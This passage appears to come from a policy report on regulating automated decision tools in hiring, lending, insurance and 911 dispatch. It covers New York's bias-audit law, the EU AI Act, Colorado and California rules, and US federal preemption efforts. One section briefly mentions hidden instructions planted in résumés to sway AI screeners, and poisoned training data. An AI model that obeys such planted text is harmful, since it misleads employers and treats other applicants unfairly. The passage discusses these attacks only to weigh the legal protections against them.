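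The best evidence on compliance comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found bias audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

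These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges whether its use of a tool meets these conditions, so two employers could use the same tool and only one would have to audit it. An employer may also send its notice by email, where the students would not have seen it.

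Eighteen audits would mean a compliance rate of about 23% if 20% of the 391 employers used covered tools, and about 6% if 80% did. Nobody outside the companies knows which figure is closer, and the study introduced the term "null compliance" for this uncertainty.

A notice also gives applicants little power. New York employers must tell candidates that they can ask for another selection process, but they don't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example because the candidate has a disability.

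### Assessing risk before use

The GDPR already requires an impact assessment before an organization uses automated processing to make decisions with serious effects on people. The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, including misuse. Public bodies, lenders, and life and health insurers will also have to assess the effects on people's rights before using these systems, but most private employers won't have to.

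California's privacy rules also require a risk assessment. For uses that began before the rules took effect, it is due by December 31, 2027. About half of US states have adopted a model bulletin from the NAIC, the state insurance regulators' association. Under the bulletin, regulators expect insurers to have a written program for managing AI risks.

Colorado dropped the impact assessments that its earlier law required. Developers must instead tell their customers about a tool's known limitations and when not to use it. That could help an employer avoid a known fault, but it doesn't require anyone to look for unknown ones.

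Companies rarely publish their assessments, so outsiders can't tell whether they find real hazards or only fill in forms.

### Testing for bias

New York's audits measure the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects members of a group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US agencies have traditionally suspected discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8, although this is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but doesn't require any particular result.

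For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116, including audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Of the 116, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. In the students' smaller collection, 96% of ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one puts the audit in the 53%.

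Missing data makes even the good results doubtful. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the law leaves such applicants out of the ratios. Suppose a tool advances *s* of the *a* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* further applicants have not given their details. If all *x* belong to that group and the tool rejected them all, the group's true selection rate is

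*s*/(*a* + *x*).

If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. If another 50 applicants missing from the calculation were all women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would fall from 45% to 30% and the ratio to 0.6. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might be below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, 28% of the ratios might be below 0.8.

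Some audits revealed almost nothing about real hiring. About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of applicants' records, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Employers can also rely on data pooled from other companies. Audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue. Such an audit may reveal little about an employer that sets its own threshold.

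The city did little to catch these problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes an audit of the city agency that enforces the law, published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025. The agency had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The auditors also made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency, so a low number of complaints doesn't show that employers were complying.

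Employers also had weak incentives to comply. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year. *Null Compliance* points out that publishing a bad audit could expose an employer to a discrimination case costing far more. The agency has accepted most of the state's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

Other laws differ on testing. Illinois bans discriminatory uses of AI in employment. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, let courts consider whether an employer tested for bias. A separate Colorado law bars insurers from discriminating unfairly through algorithms or outside data. In Europe, the July amendments let more organizations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This could reduce the missing-data problem if applicants are willing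 to share such data.

### Human review

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions, and the EU's Court of Justice has applied it to the German credit agency SCHUFA. Even when a contract or consent makes such a decision lawful, the person affected can demand human intervention and contest the outcome.

Because Article 22 and California's rules apply only when software largely replaces human judgment, a company can avoid them by adding a human reviewer. To prevent token reviews, California counts a reviewer only if that person knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. In the Uber case, an Amsterdam court rejected symbolic human involvement, but the drivers had to sue first.

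Colorado's law covers tools that materially influence a decision, even if a person makes the decision. Someone who gets an adverse outcome can ask for a trained reviewer who looks at the original evidence and doesn't simply accept the software's output. But the company must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable." If 2,000 rejected applicants asked for a review and each took 15 minutes, an employer would need 500 hours of staff time and might argue that this was unreasonable.

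Health insurance has stricter rules. In Medicare Advantage, a physician or another suitable health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. California requires the same of state-regulated plans and requires their AI tools to consider the patient's own history, not only group data. Texas bars automated systems from making such denials, wholly or partly. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial personally. Maryland and Nebraska also restrict AI denials.

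These laws give reviewers authority and, in most cases, access to evidence, but they don't set a minimum time for a review or require organizations to measure how many errors reviewers catch. An insurer whose doctors approve denials in seconds could look compliant until someone examined its logs.

### Reasons and appeals

US lenders must already give the main reasons for refusing credit, and Medicare Advantage plans must give specific reasons for denying prior authorization. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a harmful decision and of the decision's main elements. This right depends on the high-risk classification, so people should be able to use it from December 2027.

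Colorado's law gives companies 30 days after an adverse outcome to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. Unlike the state's earlier law, it doesn't expressly require companies to give the main reasons for the decision, but the attorney general can clarify what they must disclose. People can correct factual errors in their data, but not scores or predictions, and can ask for the tool's name, version and developer. An applicant rejected by five employers could then find out whether they all used the same tool, which applicants have seldom been able to do.

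Appeal rights are strongest in Medicare Advantage. If a plan upholds its own denial of care, it must send the case to an independent reviewer. Under California's privacy rules, a business must let people either opt out of automated decisions or appeal to someone who can overturn them. But the rules exempt hiring tools used only to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, if the tools work and don't unlawfully discriminate. Job applicants, who rarely have any other way to appeal, may therefore gain little from the rules.

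Strong legal rights have not prevented bad first decisions. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and consider each patient's circumstances. CMS clarified a month later that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending nursing facility care. Yet insurers reversed nearly all the appealed nursing facility denials from June 2024, and late paperwork alone probably can't explain so many reversals.

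### Reporting incidents

The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to regulators, generally within 15 days, and within 10 if someone may have died because of the system. Serious incidents include grave harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A fatal delay caused by dispatch software would count, but a loan refused because of a data error might not, unless the refusal also broke such a law.

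Colorado's earlier law would have required companies to report algorithmic discrimination to the attorney general, but the new law doesn't. Instead, from January 2028, the attorney general must report each year on enforcement actions and on how many companies got time to fix violations. That requirement expires in 2030.

Since 2026, Medicare Advantage plans have had to publish yearly prior authorization figures, including the share of requests they deny and the share they approve after appeal. These figures can reveal an insurer with unusual rates, but they don't separate software errors from human ones.

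### Resistance to manipulation

Article 15 of the AI Act sets the clearest legal duty to resist manipulation. It requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their use. Developers must, where appropriate, guard against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. Hidden instructions in a résumé seem to fit the second category.

However, the article refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties." A developer might argue that this doesn't describe a job applicant, who is allowed to submit a résumé. It describes a recruiter who tampers with the employer's own system even less well. Standards bodies or courts will have to decide how much protection is enough.

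Colorado's law and Local Law 144 impose no comparable duty. General cybersecurity rules require banks and insurers to keep out intruders, but an applicant who adds hidden keywords to a résumé is not an intruder.

### Safety, discrimination and consumer protection

The AI Act treats flaws in AI systems partly as a safety matter, since it requires risk management, accuracy, security and incident reports. California's physician-review law also has a safety element. It requires health plans to review their tools' performance periodically and make sure the tools don't harm patients. New York and Illinois treat flaws as discrimination. Colorado treats a violation of its new law as a deceptive trade practice, which makes it a consumer protection matter. The GDPR protects individual rights.

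This affects which errors a law can cover. A screener that misreads every two-column résumé could pass a New York bias audit if all groups used that layout equally often. The AI Act's accuracy requirement could still apply to it.

### Decisions that fall outside the laws

The AI Act's high-risk list leaves out home and car insurance and the detection of financial fraud. For private health insurers, it covers risk assessment and pricing, so it appears to exclude prior authorization software. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

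Colorado's exemptions are broader than its list of covered sectors suggests. Insurers subject to the state's insurance-algorithm law automatically count as compliant in their insurance business. Most duties don't apply to health plans and Colorado health providers covered by federal health privacy law, except in employment decisions. Fraud-prevention technology and medical devices under federal oversight are also exempt. The main gatekeeping uses the law still covers are hiring and lending.

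California's privacy rules exclude many small businesses and don't list insurance as a covered sector. State insurance laws generally can't regulate Medicare Advantage coverage decisions or self-insured employer health plans, which cover most US workers who get insurance through their jobs.

In the United States, the largest gap in legal duties is in emergency dispatch. Colorado's list includes "essential government services," but the law's duties fall on a "person doing business" in the state, a term that may not cover a city's 911 center. None of the US laws in the table would have required Seattle to tell callers about its software. The EU AI Act treats emergency dispatch as high-risk, but only from December 2027.

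### The case against the duties

Business groups object most to the timetable and to conflicts between rules. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, presents the US Chamber of Commerce's case against Colorado's October draft. Companies would get the final rules shortly before January 1, and the state had published no estimate of what compliance would cost. The attorney general promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations," but Crenshaw points out that this isn't binding. The Chamber wants at least 12 months to comply after the final rules, a grace period or staged deadlines. It also argues that parts of the draft go beyond the law.

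Technology and banking groups raised similar concerns about timing and conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Such conflicts do exist. For example, a résumé-ranking tool could fall under Colorado's law because it influences recruiters, but outside California's because the recruiters make real decisions. The EU's explanation for its delay also supports the complaint that companies can't prepare well without finished standards.

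Colorado has already made large concessions. Companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, and the law gives individuals no new right to sue. Lenders can use their existing federal notices if those contain the required information. The law's budget provides $46,190 and assumes 0.4 of a full-time employee, so widespread enforcement looks unlikely. At the same October hearing, EPIC, a privacy group, called for stronger rules, and two consumer groups joined its written comments.

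A short delay to let companies read the final rules seems reasonable, but during a long one, people who are refused would go without the notices and reviews. It is fair to criticize the lack of a cost estimate, but nobody has measured how many wrongful refusals these duties prevent either. New York's experience suggests that a law can require paperwork that reveals little. Gerchick and colleagues recommend creating a central public archive, using a standard format and preserving old audits, which would make the paperwork more useful at modest cost.

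### Federal efforts to override state laws

Companies that dislike differing state rules have also sought federal action. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so overriding them requires an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

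Members of Congress have since drafted both narrower and broader bills. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The proposal would block state laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Most of the state duties described here concern how employers, lenders and insurers use AI, so many would probably stay in force, though Colorado's documentation rules for developers might not.

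A Senate draft reported in September would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Its effect on gatekeeping would depend on whether it covered using AI as well as developing it. Neither draft had become law by early December, and the Colorado and California rules were still due to apply on January 1.
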